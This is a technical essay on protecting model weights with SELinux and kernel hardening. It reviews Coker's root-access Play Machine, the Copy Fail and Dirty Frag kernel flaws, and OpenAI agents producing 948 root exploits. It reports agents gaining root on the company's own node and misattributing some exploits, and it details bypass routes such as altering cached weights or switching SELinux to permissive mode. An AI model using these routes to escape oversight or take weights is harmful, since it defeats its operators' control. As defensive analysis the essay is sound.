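### What else visitors tried

The same visitor left a list of his other attempts, and more turn up elsewhere in the comments and in Coker's article:

| Attempt | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Install a rootkit, a set of tools that hides an intruder | `/bin`, `/sbin` and `/etc` were not writable |
| Have the scheduler run a program as `bofh` | The scheduler ran it with the visitor's own label |
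| Kill the administrator's shell by switching to his Unix account | The switch left the domain unchanged, and `user_t` had no rights over processes in the administrator's domains |
| Freeze `chage`, a program that can read `/etc/shadow`, and take the file from it | `chage` ran in its own domain, which the visitor could neither signal nor inspect |
| Create a device file for the raw disk | The file system was mounted with an option that disables device files |
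| Enter a directory tree of the visitor's own making with `chroot` | The domain lacked the permission |

The man with the rootkit asked Coker for help installing it. The mount option that stopped the device file is an ordinary Unix precaution, like the separate partition for `/root`. SELinux might well have refused both attempts anyway, but neither got far enough to test it.

Attacks that exhausted the machine's resources worked very well because SELinux does not limit how much of a resource a process may consume. Visitors filled the disk, used up the memory and started programs that copied themselves endlessly, although the conditions of use excluded such attacks. Coker (2008) reports in *Play Machine Downtime* that one attack in August 2008 kept the machine offline for about two days.

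### What they broke

Visitors found several real holes, most of them early on. On the first day at LinuxTag, one visitor believed he could work out the boot loader's password from a file in `/boot`, and Coker closed off the directory. The day after the `/etc/shadow` report, another found that anyone could write to `/dev/nvram`, the memory that holds the computer's start-up settings. He could have made the machine unbootable, or perhaps made the kernel start with weaker security. In both cases the policy allowed too much access, and Coker corrected it at once.

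In February 2003 a contest that Coker ran at a conference exposed a different kind of hole. Up to 30 people at times watched one person attack the machine. One contestant read a file in another account through `crontab`, the program for editing a user's scheduled jobs. `crontab` opens the editor named in the user's settings, and it ran that editor with more rights than the user's own shell had. The attack stayed within one role, so it could not reach Coker's own account.

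The most serious break came in February 2008, when a visitor changed the password of `bofh`. Any user can start `passwd`, which runs in a domain that can alter `/etc/shadow`, so `passwd` rather than the kernel must check whose password the user may change. Debian's version checked the SELinux policy only if the target account had a different user number from the person running it. The visitor and `bofh` both had user number 0, so `passwd` skipped that check.

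Coker knew about this problem. He had given the `passwd` program file a label that stopped it from changing passwords, but he removed that protection when he accidentally ran `restorecon`, which resets labels to their defaults. The management tool of the time didn't let him change the default for that file. *SE Linux Play Machine and Passwords* (Coker, 2008) describes the repair, which Debian adopted. When root runs the new `passwd`, it always checks whether the program that started it has permission to change other users' passwords.

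The visitor later wrote that he had tried to log in to `bofh` with the new password and failed. Coker saw no reason why the login should have failed. He still counted the incident as a breach because it had locked him out of password logins to his own account. The machine stayed offline from 11 February to 18 March.

Coker reports no case of a visitor reaching the administrator's role or escaping from the machine, but he could not rule out either. The password change came two days after a kernel flaw was discovered in `vmsplice`, a call for moving data between programs. By then the machine ran as a guest under Xen, a hypervisor (software that runs several virtual machines on one computer). Someone had claimed that an attacker inside a guest could use the flaw to destabilise the host. Coker (2008) says in *Trust and My SE Linux Play Machine* that he assumed the worst and reinstalled both host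 and guest. He also used Xen to make it easier to watch visitors from outside the guest. This would help him detect a noisy intruder, but someone who quietly took over the kernel might go unnoticed and would have little reason to report it in the comments.

### An AppArmor play machine

When a visitor asked whether there was a play machine for AppArmor, Coker replied that it would be possible but nobody had bothered. There is now one that runs Ubuntu 24.04 and offers root logins with the password "apparmor". Its page is titled *Free root access on an Apparmor machine!*, and the developer roddhjav (2025) put the project on GitHub in June 2025.

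AppArmor normally leaves an administrator's shell without a profile, so this server uses `apparmor.d`, a collection of profiles, in a mode meant to cover the full system. Visitors can read the profiles and use Python, Go and a C compiler. The machine also serves its own web page. Changing the rules requires either the `mac_admin` capability and write access to certain files, or access to a program that already has the capability.

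The page says that only AppArmor secures the machine. It reports no attacks or results, so the project shows that somebody can build such a server with path-based rules, but not how well the server resists attacks. The part about programs that already have the capability matters because the University of Toronto's *Vulnerability advisory CrackArmor* describes how an unprivileged user could trick such programs into loading or removing AppArmor profiles.

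### Would it have protected model weights?

If Coker had put a weights file on his machine and given it the type `weights_t`, with no rule allowing `user_t` to read it, the kernel would have refused a visitor with root, just as it did for `/etc/shadow`. Hostile people with root shells tested refusals of this kind for years. The play machine is therefore good evidence that a root shell in a properly confined domain need not be able to read the weights, and much better evidence than the 2025 test with ResNet-18.

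The play machine is poor evidence about the rest of a model server. The `crontab` and `passwd` attacks each used a program that the visitor could start and that had more rights than the visitor. A bug in `locate`, a program that searches an index of file names, similarly let someone list Coker's home directory. The inference program on a model server also has more rights than the strangers whose requests it handles. On the play machine, only small system utilities had that role, and visitors still exploited three of them.

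SELinux took power away from the root account and left it with `bofh`, the administrator's account, and nothing on the machine restrained Coker, who controlled it. One visitor jokingly offered him $3.14159 million for the `bofh` password, and Coker answered that people had offered stolen credit cards and other junk before. People would make more serious offers for access to an account that can change the policy on a frontier developer's server.

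The host was another way in. Whoever controls a hypervisor can ordinarily read a guest's memory and disk without any request reaching the guest's kernel, so SELinux in the guest can't block the access. This is a risk for a company that keeps its weights on rented machines, though it wasn't for Coker, who owned the computer (in 2015 it was in his bedroom).

Attackers also had little to gain. The machine held no secret data, and Coker said that losing a cheap second-hand computer was no great matter. An attacker with an unpublished kernel exploit would have been foolish to use it there, because Coker might have noticed and reported the flaw. Twelve years without a known escape is therefore very weak evidence of how well such a system would resist attackers who can afford these exploits and want something worth stealing.

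Coker used other protections alongside SELinux. He put packet filters on the Play Machine and on a separate firewall, and for a time let the machine connect only to a web proxy. He later removed `ping` and `telnet` because visitors were using them to attack other computers. The machine's network segment had less access to his internal network than the general internet did. When people challenged him to move the machine onto the internal network if he really trusted SELinux, he cited his own past mistakes and bugs in the Linux kernel, and said that several layers of protection are always best. On his page, he says that anyone who has to ask whether to run a play machine should not run one, and he advises against giving hostile users root on a real server.

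Coker was most cautious about the kernel. He wrote in 2008 that SELinux had blocked some local exploits, but that attackers would find others it couldn't block or rewrite the old ones to avoid the policy, so it was best to assume that SELinux systems are vulnerable to local exploits. Eighteen years later, in *Copy Fail on Debian and SE Linux*, Coker (2026) tried a new exploit on a vulnerable kernel. The exploit failed for a confined user but gave Coker a root shell where the policy permitted the call it needed.

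## Kernel flaws in 2026: what access rules stopped and what they did not

The exploit that Coker tried used Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a Linux kernel flaw. Anyone who could run a program on a machine could use the flaw to change the kernel's cached copy of a file they were only allowed to read. Attackers often combine local flaws like this with remote ones, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* points out. A hijacked model server would let an attacker run code on the machine, and so would a malicious dataset like the one at Hugging Face.

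### Writing to a file without write permission

*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) disclosed the flaw on 29 April on behalf of the team behind Xint Code, an AI tool that searches source code for security flaws. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, had noticed that programs could feed pages from the page cache directly into the kernel's encryption code. He gave the tool a short hint about this, and Copy Fail was the most serious flaw it found in a scan of about an hour.

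Three kernel changes combined to cause the flaw. In 2011 developers added an encryption routine that used some of its caller's memory as scratch space. In 2015 they let ordinary programs use such routines through a type of socket called AF_ALG. An optimisation in 2017 made input and output share the same memory, so the scratch space could fall on a cached page of a file. Im notes that each change was reasonable in isolation.

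Each use of the flaw changes four bytes, and the attacker chooses the file, the position and the new value. Unlike Dirty Cow, a well-known kernel flaw from 2016, this one doesn't require lucky timing to exploit. An obvious target is `su`, which runs as root no matter who starts it. Im's team ran the same 732-byte script on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, RHEL and SUSE and got a root shell on all four.

The kernel's security team received the report on 23 March, and the fix entered the main kernel on 1 April. Four weeks later, many servers still had no official update. The flaw dates from version 4.14. On disclosure day, a message on the mailing list of Openwall (2026), a Linux security project, warned that versions before 6.18 had no fix. Three of the four systems in Im's test ran such versions.

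### Why the kernel refused the confined user

Coker ran the public exploit on Debian with a vulnerable kernel, from an account in `user_t`. The exploit failed with "Permission denied", and the audit log showed that SELinux had blocked a Python process in that domain from creating a socket.

SELinux has a separate class, `alg_socket`, for the sockets that lead to the kernel's encryption code. Debian's policy has no rule that lets `user_t` create one, so the Copy Fail exploit never reached the faulty routine, though the flaw remained in the kernel. Nobody had to foresee Copy Fail for the policy to block it, because type enforcement denies any access that the policy doesn't explicitly allow.

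Where the policy permitted the socket, the same script on the same kernel gave Coker a root shell. The policy permits it for unconfined logins, the default on Debian, because a single rule gives all unconfined domains full use of these sockets. Coker explains that policy writers don't usually worry about such a rule, since unconfined domains are supposed to have full access to the system. The rule becomes a problem when an unconfined process isn't root, as in an ordinary user's login.

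The successful attack also left less evidence in the SELinux log, because there was no denial to log. Coker instead found two lines in the kernel's message log. One recorded that `su` had launched a shell in an unusual way. The other also appears when the exploit fails on a patched kernel, so by itself it shows only that someone tried the exploit.

Coker then searched the policy for other domains that could create the sockets and found the network manager, the Bluetooth service and, in newer releases, the disk volume manager. An attacker would need another bug to take over the network manager or the Bluetooth service. A bigger gap was that `user_t` could start the X display server and, from a graphical session, Wine and Mono in unconfined domains. Wine and Mono run software written for Windows and .NET. Confining a login therefore protects the machine only if the user cannot start something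 unconfined from it. Coker advised confining logins, removing the policy modules for Wine and Mono, and upgrading the kernel.

None of the five programs on the illustrative model server has a rule for these sockets, so the kernel would refuse them too. An assertion would keep a later edit from changing that:

```
neverallow { intake_t trainer_t publisher_t inference_t gateway_t }
           self:alg_socket create;
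```

### A deny rule for containers

Containers were more exposed than Coker's confined user, because their standard policy could allow the sockets. Feistel Party's *Deny alg_socket to Containers with SELinux to Mitigate CVE‑2026‑31431* (2026), a blog post from two days after the disclosure, gives a command that finds every rule letting a container domain create them and turns it into a `deny` rule. For `container_t`, the result would look like this, with a shortened list of permissions:

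```
(deny container_t container_t (alg_socket (create bind accept read write)))
```

SELinux's tools have supported `deny` rules only since 2023. When an administrator loads one, the tools remove the listed combinations from $A$, the set of permitted accesses. The blogger tested the rules with a container running OpenSSL, a common encryption program. The container could use the kernel's encryption code before the rules were loaded and got an error afterwards. Most applications don't need this access, so the rules should break very little.

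The command skips unconfined domains. The only relevant one on the blogger's machine was `container_runtime_t`, which covers the container engine and privileged containers in rootless mode. The blogger calls this "probably OK", which seems right for the engine but doubtful for the containers. In rootless mode an ordinary account runs the engine, so even a privileged container lacks root on the host, but Copy Fail could give it root.

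Administrators without SELinux had other ways to block the sockets. Feistel Party also tested a systemd setting that denies them to one service at a time, and it worked for both containers and ordinary programs. Many people blocked the faulty module from loading, but this has no effect on several common enterprise kernels that have the code built in. A boot option can switch the code off on those kernels, and Solar Designer (2026) confirmed in *CVE-2026-31431* that it stopped the exploit on Rocky Linux 9.7.

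### Dirty Frag

On 7 May the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, an attack that chains two more flaws of the same kind, CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500. Both are in the kernel's network code and let a user write to the page cache. The University of Toronto's *Linux kernel privilege escalation vulnerability “Dirty Flag”* (2026), which gets the attack's name wrong, said that a working exploit was already public and that there were no official patches yet. Other people had found the same bugs, which broke the agreed period of secrecy. iTnews reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, said at the time that different groups were reporting the same issues within days of each other.

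Disabling the component behind Copy Fail did not protect against Dirty Frag, according to Kim's FAQ, copied on CodeKK. Many automated alerts were also no help at first because they depend on CVE numbers, and Dirty Frag did not have one yet, according to SANS ISC.

In *Dirty Frag on Debian and SE Linux* (2026), Coker repeated his experiment with the new exploit. It failed for an account in `user_t` because the kernel refused to let it create a user namespace or an `rxrpc_socket`, which leads to one of the two flawed components. Coker then restored the unconfined policy, which he had removed for the first test, and assigned it to another account, where the exploit worked. He concludes only that the confined setup resists this form of the attack, and somebody might well find a version that avoids both refusals.

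Still, the confined login had now stopped two exploits with no change to its rules in between, while the fix aimed at Copy Fail's component had stopped only one.

The patch for one of the Dirty Frag flaws introduced a new flaw, Fragnesia. *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Solar Designer, 2026) includes an analysis by Kim, who put the period of exposure at about nine days. The attack generally requires permission to create user namespaces. The kernel denied `user_t` that permission in Coker's test, so his confined account would probably have been safe from Fragnesia too, but this is an inference rather than a test result.

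### What page-cache flaws mean for weights

Im's examples are system programs, so the consequences for model weights have to be inferred. The clearest is that denying write permission no longer guarantees integrity. The single-server policy lets `inference_t` read the released weights but not write to them. With Copy Fail, anyone who hijacked the inference program could use that read permission to change the cached weights, if the policy also let the program reach the faulty socket.

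Large models commonly store weights in 16-bit formats, so a four-byte write can change two weights. Replacing a whole model this way would take far too long. An attacker would do better to change a few chosen weights or a small file that the server also reads. For example, a text file with the model's standing instructions might be 2,000 bytes long, so 500 writes could replace all of it.

Training scripts would be another good target. If researchers on the illustrative server can read the approved scripts, a page-cache flaw would let them change the code after review, and the altered code would run in `trainer_t` with access to the training data and checkpoints.

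The file on disk stays the same because the kernel never marks the altered page as changed, so it doesn't write the page back. Recovery is easy, since the next read gets the original once the kernel drops the page from its cache or the machine restarts. But a restart also destroys the evidence, which makes investigation harder. A program that copies the file while the altered page is still in the cache would save the change permanently in the copy. For instance, the publisher could read an altered checkpoint from the cache and save it to disk as an official release.

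Im warns that tools comparing checksums of the files on disk will miss the change. An ordinary program that reads the file on the same machine should get the altered data, but only while the altered page is still in the cache. The safest check for weights would therefore cover the data the server uses. The server could copy the weights into its own memory, hash that copy and compare the result with a value from another machine. Hashing the mapped file first and copying it later would give an attacker time to alter the cached data between the two steps.

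These flaws don't let a program read files it couldn't read before, so they don't expose the weights directly, but they could expose them through shared code. Many domains can read the same system libraries, and the inference program runs code from them. If an attacker in a weaker domain changes the cached copy of a library, the attacker's code could end up running in `inference_t`, which is allowed to read the weights. SELinux would still allow this because the library's label hasn't changed. Containers have the same problem because all containers on a host share its page cache, which is why Im describes Copy Fail as a way out of a container.

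### Root inside a domain and control of the kernel

After the Dirty Frag attack succeeded, Coker ran `id`. His user ID was now 0, but he was still in the domain `unconfined_t`, so the exploit had made him root without changing his SELinux label. He could do almost anything only because `unconfined_t` is allowed to do almost anything. A root shell with the label `user_t` would have been much like the one that visitors to the Play Machine got, and it couldn't have opened a file of type `weights_t`.

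An exploit that can write to any part of the kernel's memory can change SELinux's own data, which includes the label of each process, the table of earlier decisions and the setting for enforcing or permissive mode. The attacker can then give his own process the label `inference_t` or switch enforcement off. This follows from where SELinux stores its data, but neither Coker nor Im describes an exploit that did it.

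| What the exploit gives | What SELinux can still do | Can the attacker get the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Root in the attacker's own domain | Enforce all the rules for that domain | Only if the domain can read them or reach a program that can |
| Changes to cached files | Enforce the rules, but on programs the attacker may have altered | Possibly, through code that the inference program runs |
| Writes to any kernel memory | Nothing reliable | Yes, if they are on the machine |

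In practice, the rows overlap. Many kernel exploits gain root by overwriting a process's user ID in kernel memory. Such an exploit may leave the process's SELinux label unchanged only because its author had no need to change it. So a label that is still confined after an attack is only weak evidence that the attacker couldn't have removed it.

A policy is much more valuable when it keeps an attacker from reaching a kernel flaw than when it restricts him afterwards, because once he controls kernel memory, he can edit the data that the restrictions depend on.

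### OpenAI's 948 routes to root

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents used a known kernel flaw to become root on one of the company's worker nodes, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*. In October the company set agents to look for unknown ones. It published the results on 4 November in *A thousand fewer paths to root*, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* gives the figures for each stage:

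| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing code that ordinary users can reach | About 7% of the kernel |
| Searching it for flaws | 2,308 candidates in 12 hours |
| Triggering each candidate in a virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours |
| Writing exploits | 1,169 that gave root, 291 that leaked information |
| Grouping the root exploits by flaw | 948 distinct flaws |

The run cost $1,213,430 in model usage fees, or about $1,280 per flaw. iTnews reports that a similar run in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 flaws at about $3,094 each. The cost per flaw fell by more than half in three months, even though kernel developers kept fixing bugs during that time.

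The agents' reports weren't always right. In an early run they reported 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of those had used a different unknown flaw from the one assigned. Those 20 still gained root, but they would have distorted a count of distinct flaws. OpenAI added an independent check and says its researchers review every exploit and patch before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

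Outsiders can't yet check much of this. OpenAI hasn't named the Linux distribution and is withholding details of ten exploitation techniques it believes are new. It didn't name the model at first, but ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* attributes the work to GPT-6 Cyber, unveiled a day after the post. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* says the report also reads like "guerilla marketing", but accepts that nobody should ignore the results. The patches will be the best test, because kernel maintainers can judge each one themselves.

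By the end of the ten-day exercise, 61 of the flaws had patches in the main kernel, 43 had patches waiting, and people were discussing another 299 in public. The remaining 545 were in none of these groups. On 8 November Linus Torvalds wrote that fixes now seemed to be arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

The target machines ran a stock desktop system with its standard protections on. Neither Help Net Security nor iTnews mentions SELinux or a confined domain. Such a system normally leaves the user's login unconfined, or has AppArmor profiles only for particular programs, so the 948 flaws are probably ones an unconfined user could reach. It is unknown how many of them a program in `inference_t` could reach. OpenAI could find out fairly easily by running its existing exploits from a confined account.

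OpenAI also tested a harder target, an adapted version of kernelCTF, Google's contest for breaking into a hardened kernel with fewer exposed features. There the agents produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours for $32,936. OpenAI spent far less on this test, so the drop from 948 to 21 doesn't show that hardening removed nearly all the flaws. At the October run's average price, the same money would have bought about 26 exploits on the desktop system. Each exploit on the hardened kernel cost about $1,570, only around a fifth more. These figures don't show how many flaws a longer search of the hardened kernel would have found, and they give little reason to think that hardening alone makes an attack expensive.

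### Is an ordinary account as good as root?

OpenAI's researchers advise treating a low-privileged account on an unpatched system as "functionally equivalent to root access" for a well-resourced attacker. This is a sound working assumption for an ordinary unconfined login. Copy Fail and Dirty Frag turned such a login into root using public code, and the October run suggests hundreds more flaws like them exist.

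The warning is too mild in one respect, because the October exploits worked against the latest kernel. Installing every available update would not have stopped an attacker with the same pipeline. Updates do protect against the far larger number of attackers who wait for someone else to publish an exploit.

For a confined account the statement goes further than the evidence. Coker's account in `user_t` was on a vulnerable kernel both times and didn't become root. But two blocked exploits are a very small sample, and neither had been written to get around SELinux. Suppose a domain's rules keep an attacker away from a fraction $b$ of the 948 flaws. He still has

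$$948 \times (1 - b)$$

to choose from. If the rules block 99% of them, he has about nine, and he needs one. A narrow policy can raise the cost of an attack considerably, since he has to find those nine among all the others. It can't make the kernel safe against someone willing to pay for the search, and $1.2 million is not much to spend on stealing the weights of a frontier model.

The SELinux domains for programs that handle the weights should stop more kernel exploits than `user_t`, which has to allow what a person needs to do their work. An inference program needs to make only a few kinds of kernel request, but some of them reach the GPU driver, where SELinux has little control.

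### Putting a second kernel in the way

OpenAI also recommends isolating workloads with tools such as Firecracker and gVisor, so that a kernel flaw does less damage. Firecracker, which Amazon developed, runs each workload in a micro-virtual machine, which starts quickly because it has very few simulated devices. Each workload gets its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits that kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, they need another flaw, either in Firecracker or in the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines.

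gVisor, from Google, doesn't start a full Linux kernel. It puts a program between the container and the host that handles most of the container's requests itself, and that program makes only a limited range of requests to the host's kernel. According to Bugcrowd, a security company, Copy Fail affected neither tool because neither shares the host's kernel with the workload. That is slightly loose for gVisor, which does run on the host's kernel, but the container can't call the faulty code there directly.

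Bugcrowd puts shared Kubernetes clusters and sandboxes for AI-written code in its highest risk group and recommends moving them to micro-virtual machines or gVisor. It considers the normal patching schedule sufficient where each customer already has a separate host or virtual machine.

The isolating software also has flaws. iTnews reports that when OpenAI tested its infrastructure, it found many vulnerabilities in gVisor, Docker and Kata, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. OpenAI disclosed them and helped patch them. An attacker now needs two working exploits instead of one to take over the host. This is a real improvement, but the October prices suggest that a second exploit may not cost much either.

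How much this isolation protects the weights depends on where they are. If the inference program and its weights are in the same micro-virtual machine, an attacker who takes over that machine's kernel can read them without touching the host, and the isolation would protect only the other workloads on the computer. It is more useful around programs that handle untrusted material and don't need the weights, such as the intake program or a tool that converts uploaded model files. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw from one of these programs would control a kernel with no weights in its memory or on its disks.

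SELinux can still limit an attacker on the host, where sVirt labels each virtual machine's process with its own pair of categories. An attacker who breaks out through a bug in that process is still confined to its domain and can't open the other virtual machines' disk files. The labels may not stop an attacker who breaks out through a bug in the host's kernel.

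## An operator with full root: what the kernel can still refuse

On a stock Red Hat system, an authorized operator can get the weights with ordinary administration tools, without exploiting a kernel flaw, because administrators' logins are unconfined.

The owner can confine an administrator's root shell. Red Hat describes how to map the administrator's account to the SELinux user `sysadm_u`, whose sessions run in the domain `sysadm_t`. The session keeps that label when the administrator becomes root with `sudo`. If the policy author has kept `weights_t` out of the groups of file types that `sysadm_t` may read, the kernel denies this root shell access to the weights, as it refused visitors to the Play Machine.

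Those visitors had no work to do on the machine, but an operator has to install updates, repair a server that won't start and replace parts. Each of these jobs gives the operator powers that can be used to remove the kernel's restrictions.

### Permissive mode and new policies

Root can switch SELinux to permissive mode with one command, and the change lasts until the next restart. An operator could make the switch, copy the weights and switch back within minutes, and anyone who checked the mode the next day would see "Enforcing". Making a single domain permissive, or loading a policy with one extra `allow` rule, is harder to notice because the system stays in enforcing mode.

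According to Linux man-pages' *security_load_policy(3)*, nobody can disable SELinux in a running kernel once it has loaded its first policy. Root can at most make it permissive, but that is all a thief needs.

These changes require the SELinux permissions that visitors to the Play Machine lacked. A policy can therefore protect itself as long as the operator cannot enter any domain that has those permissions.

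In 2005 Coker proposed a switch that takes these permissions away from everyone. Smalley (2005), in *disable setenforce*, quotes the proposal and points out that Coker had attached the wrong patch. The switch is an SELinux boolean, `secure_mode_policyload`, and standard policies now include it. In the policy source that Fedora publishes, the right to load a policy depends on a condition. For the administrator's domain, it amounts to this:

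```
if (!secure_mode_policyload) {
    allow sysadm_t security_t:security load_policy;
}
```

Turning the boolean on removes the rule from $A$, the set of permitted accesses, until the next restart. It also blocks changes of mode. In *CentOS 5 RBAC*, Smalley explained this to a user who was surprised that neither his system administrator nor his security administrator could change the mode any more.

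All other booleans freeze as well, because otherwise root could turn this one off. PeBenito (2011), in *RFC*, suggested giving this boolean its own label so that the rest could still change. Freezing them all is better for a model server, because root then can't turn off `deny_ptrace`, which stops debuggers from attaching to the inference program.

The lock has not always worked. In April 2014, Szymczak (2014) reported in *SELinux boolean* that root on Fedora 20 could turn the boolean off again and then change the mode. Fedora released a fix about five weeks later. In a thread that Zhang (2023) started on Fedora's SELinux mailing list, Zdenek Pytela of Red Hat showed the lock working on Fedora 37, but Zhang ran the same commands on two systems and could undo it on both. Pytela suspected that something else had changed on Zhang's systems. An owner who relies on the boolean should test it on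 the actual server, which takes a minute.

Someone else in that thread doubted the whole idea because root could add a boot option that disables SELinux and then restart. Root can do this, and only control over what the machine boots can prevent it. The lock also doesn't cover file labels, so the owner still has to keep the operator away from the relabelling program and its list of path patterns.

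### Changing the running kernel

Root can normally load modules, such as drivers, into a running kernel, and a malicious module could switch SELinux off. Coker's 2005 proposal included a second boolean, `secure_mode_insmod`, that stops all module loading. He warned against setting it at boot, because most machines load drivers for devices such as network cards later. A model server would have to load its GPU driver before turning the boolean on.

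Loading modules is only one of the ways root can get into the kernel. Matthew Garrett, who spent seven years getting a feature called lockdown into Linux, explains on his blog, mjg59, that root is a privileged user distinct from the kernel, but that the boundary between them used to be very porous. Root could write to kernel memory through a device file, load hardware tables that made the kernel overwrite parts of itself, or use kexec to start a new kernel directly from the running one. Garrett noted in *Linux kernel lockdown and UEFI Secure Boot* (2018) that kexec made it easy to get around a rule that only signed modules may load.

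Lockdown, which arrived in Linux 5.4, closes many of these routes together. Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)* lists the restrictions, and several of them matter for weights:

| What lockdown denies root | Why it matters for weights |
|---|---|
| Loading a module without a valid signature | The module could switch SELinux off |
| Starting an unsigned kernel with kexec | The new kernel could run without a policy |
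| Using the device files that expose memory | Main memory holds cached weights |
| Direct access to the memory of PCI devices | A GPU is a PCI device and holds the weights in use |
| Hibernating to an unencrypted disk | The saved image contains what was in memory |

Lockdown has no rules about ordinary files, so by itself it doesn't stop root from reading the weights. A commenter on Garrett's post objected that root in `unconfined_t` can still change the SELinux policy and file labels while lockdown is on. SELinux, in turn, can't protect itself from an operator who can rewrite the kernel, so a server needs both lockdown and an SELinux policy that the operator cannot change.

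Lockdown has two modes. Integrity mode stops root from changing the kernel, and confidentiality mode also stops root from reading kernel memory. Garrett recommends integrity mode for general-purpose systems because confidentiality mode blocks many legitimate tools for tracing and measuring the kernel. But the kernel can reach nearly all of main memory, including the page cache, so a tool that can read whatever the kernel can may find model weights there. The owner of a server with valuable weights should use confidentiality mode or deny those tools through SELinux.

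Garrett describes a compromise in which SELinux blocks such tools for most processes but permits them for one label, with signature checks on any program that runs under that label. This is possible because lockdown is now a Linux security module. In *Why lock down the kernel*, Garrett (2017) argued against making it one, partly because it would be hard to stay compatible with existing policies. Two years later he had changed his approach, and *Lockdown as a security module* (Corbet, 2019) reports on version 34 of the patches.

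A module's signature shows who approved it but not that it's safe, so an operator could load an old signed driver with a known flaw and use it to attack the kernel. GPU drivers are a particular weak spot because some systems compile the driver on the server and sign it with a key stored there. If root can read that key, root can sign any module. Building and signing the driver on another machine is safer. Lockdown also does nothing about flaws in the kernel itself, such as those OpenAI's agents found.

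### Restarting into a different system

The settings described so far apply only to the running kernel. An operator who can restart the machine may be able to boot a different kernel, or the same one with SELinux off. Garrett writes in his slides that if root can replace the kernel on disk, the boundary between root and the kernel "isn't interesting".

Secure Boot addresses this in the firmware, the built-in software that starts the computer. The firmware holds a set of public keys and runs a boot loader only if its signature matches one of them. The boot loader checks the kernel in the same way. Garrett (2018), in *Kernel lockdown for secure boot*, quotes the kernel developer Andy Lutomirski, who wanted to extend this chain from the kernel to a verified startup system and then to the rest of the software.

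On many ordinary installations, the chain of signatures stops at the kernel. The boot options and startup files are unsigned, so an operator can start the genuine kernel with an option that turns SELinux off. The owner can close this gap by packing the kernel, startup files and options into a single signed file. Old kernels are harder to deal with, because a kernel from before the Copy Fail fix still has a valid signature, and Secure Boot will start it unless someone has added it to the firmware's list of revoked software.

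The chain also has to cover the programs on disk. The Linux feature dm-verity does this for a read-only system image. It divides the image into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and computes a 32-byte hash of each. It then packs 128 hashes into a block, hashes those blocks, and repeats until a single hash remains. The owner puts that final hash in the signed boot file. When the kernel reads a block from disk, it checks the hashes up to the final hash, and the read fails if the block has changed.

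The released weights could have an image of their own. The 200-gigabyte file from the earlier example fills 52,428,800 blocks, so the layers of hashes need

$$409{,}600 + 3{,}200 + 25 + 1 = 412{,}826$$

further blocks, or about 1.7 gigabytes. That is less than 1% extra. The check protects only against changes, and anyone with permission to read the weights can still read them. It also happens when data comes off the disk, so a page-cache flaw such as Copy Fail could still alter the copy in memory.

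When a read-only image is impractical, for instance because programs change often, the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can check files individually. Its measuring mode records a hash of each file that a program opens or runs, which helps investigators but doesn't block access. Its appraisal mode blocks files whose hash or signature is wrong. A companion feature, EVM, protects the attributes stored with a file, including its SELinux label, which matters if an operator moves the disk to another computer and edits the labels there.

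### Disk keys that depend on the boot

None of this stops an operator from removing the disk and reading it elsewhere. Encryption does, if the operator can't get the key. The usual design stores the key in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that releases it only after the expected software has started. Each stage of the boot hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the TPM, which combines it with the value already in a register:

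$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, h)$$

Here $h$ is the hash of the next stage, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values. Software has no command to set the register to a value of its choice, so a program that starts later can't hide what ran before it. If the final value differs from the one the owner registered, the TPM doesn't release the disk key.

An operator who boots from a USB stick or changes the boot options therefore finds the disk still encrypted. This can also stop an operator who boots an old signed kernel, because that kernel has a different hash. But every legitimate update changes the hash too, and somebody has to authorise the new value. To avoid that work, some installations tie the key only to the Secure Boot settings, and then any signed kernel can unlock the disk.

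Disk encryption leaves two more gaps. Owners usually keep a recovery key in case the TPM or the mainboard fails, and whoever has that key can read the disk on any machine. The disk is also unlocked once the machine has started, and from then on only the access rules and lockdown protect the weights from root.

### Firmware, console and hypervisor

Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets an operator use the console, switch the power, attach a virtual disk and change firmware settings remotely. The server's kernel doesn't handle these requests, so it cannot refuse them. An operator with the controller's password may be able to turn off Secure Boot or add their own signing key. The TPM should then withhold the disk key, because its registers also record Secure Boot's settings. It's still best to give the controller's password to someone who has no root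 account on the server.

Physical access is harder to defend against. For example, researchers have captured disk keys from the wires between a TPM chip and the processor. A TPM inside the processor has no such wires, but someone with enough time and equipment may still be able to read the memory of a running machine.

If the server is a virtual machine, the hypervisor is another way in, as it was on the Play Machine. The guest's TPM is usually software controlled by whoever runs the hypervisor, so a correct register value is not proof for anyone who distrusts that person.

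### Three administrators instead of one

Owners can also divide root's work among several people, and SELinux has three roles for this. In a 2006 discussion on a Red Hat mailing list, *Separation between secadm and sysadm problem*, Klaus Weidner of the security company atsec proposed how to divide the duties. A reply from Bruzenak (2006) quotes the part about the security administrator.

| Role | Duties in Weidner's proposal |
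|---|---|
| Security administrator (`secadm_r`) | Relabel files, set users' security levels, load policies, change the mode |
| Audit administrator (`auditadm_r`) | Set audit rules, control the audit service, read and delete logs |
| System administrator (`sysadm_r`) | Everything else that root traditionally does, including installing packages and managing accounts |

By default, Red Hat's policy gives the system administrator role, `sysadm_r`, the rights of the security administrator role, `secadm_r`. Under the multi-level policy, the owner can separate the two by disabling the `sysadm_secadm` module. A system administrator who then tries to re-enable the module as root gets "Permission denied", and can't read the loaded policy either. Coker had argued in the 2006 discussion that system administrators should be able to query the policy to find out why programs fail. Red Hat warns owners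 to check that the security administrator can log in before they disable the module, because otherwise they may lock everyone out of changing the policy.

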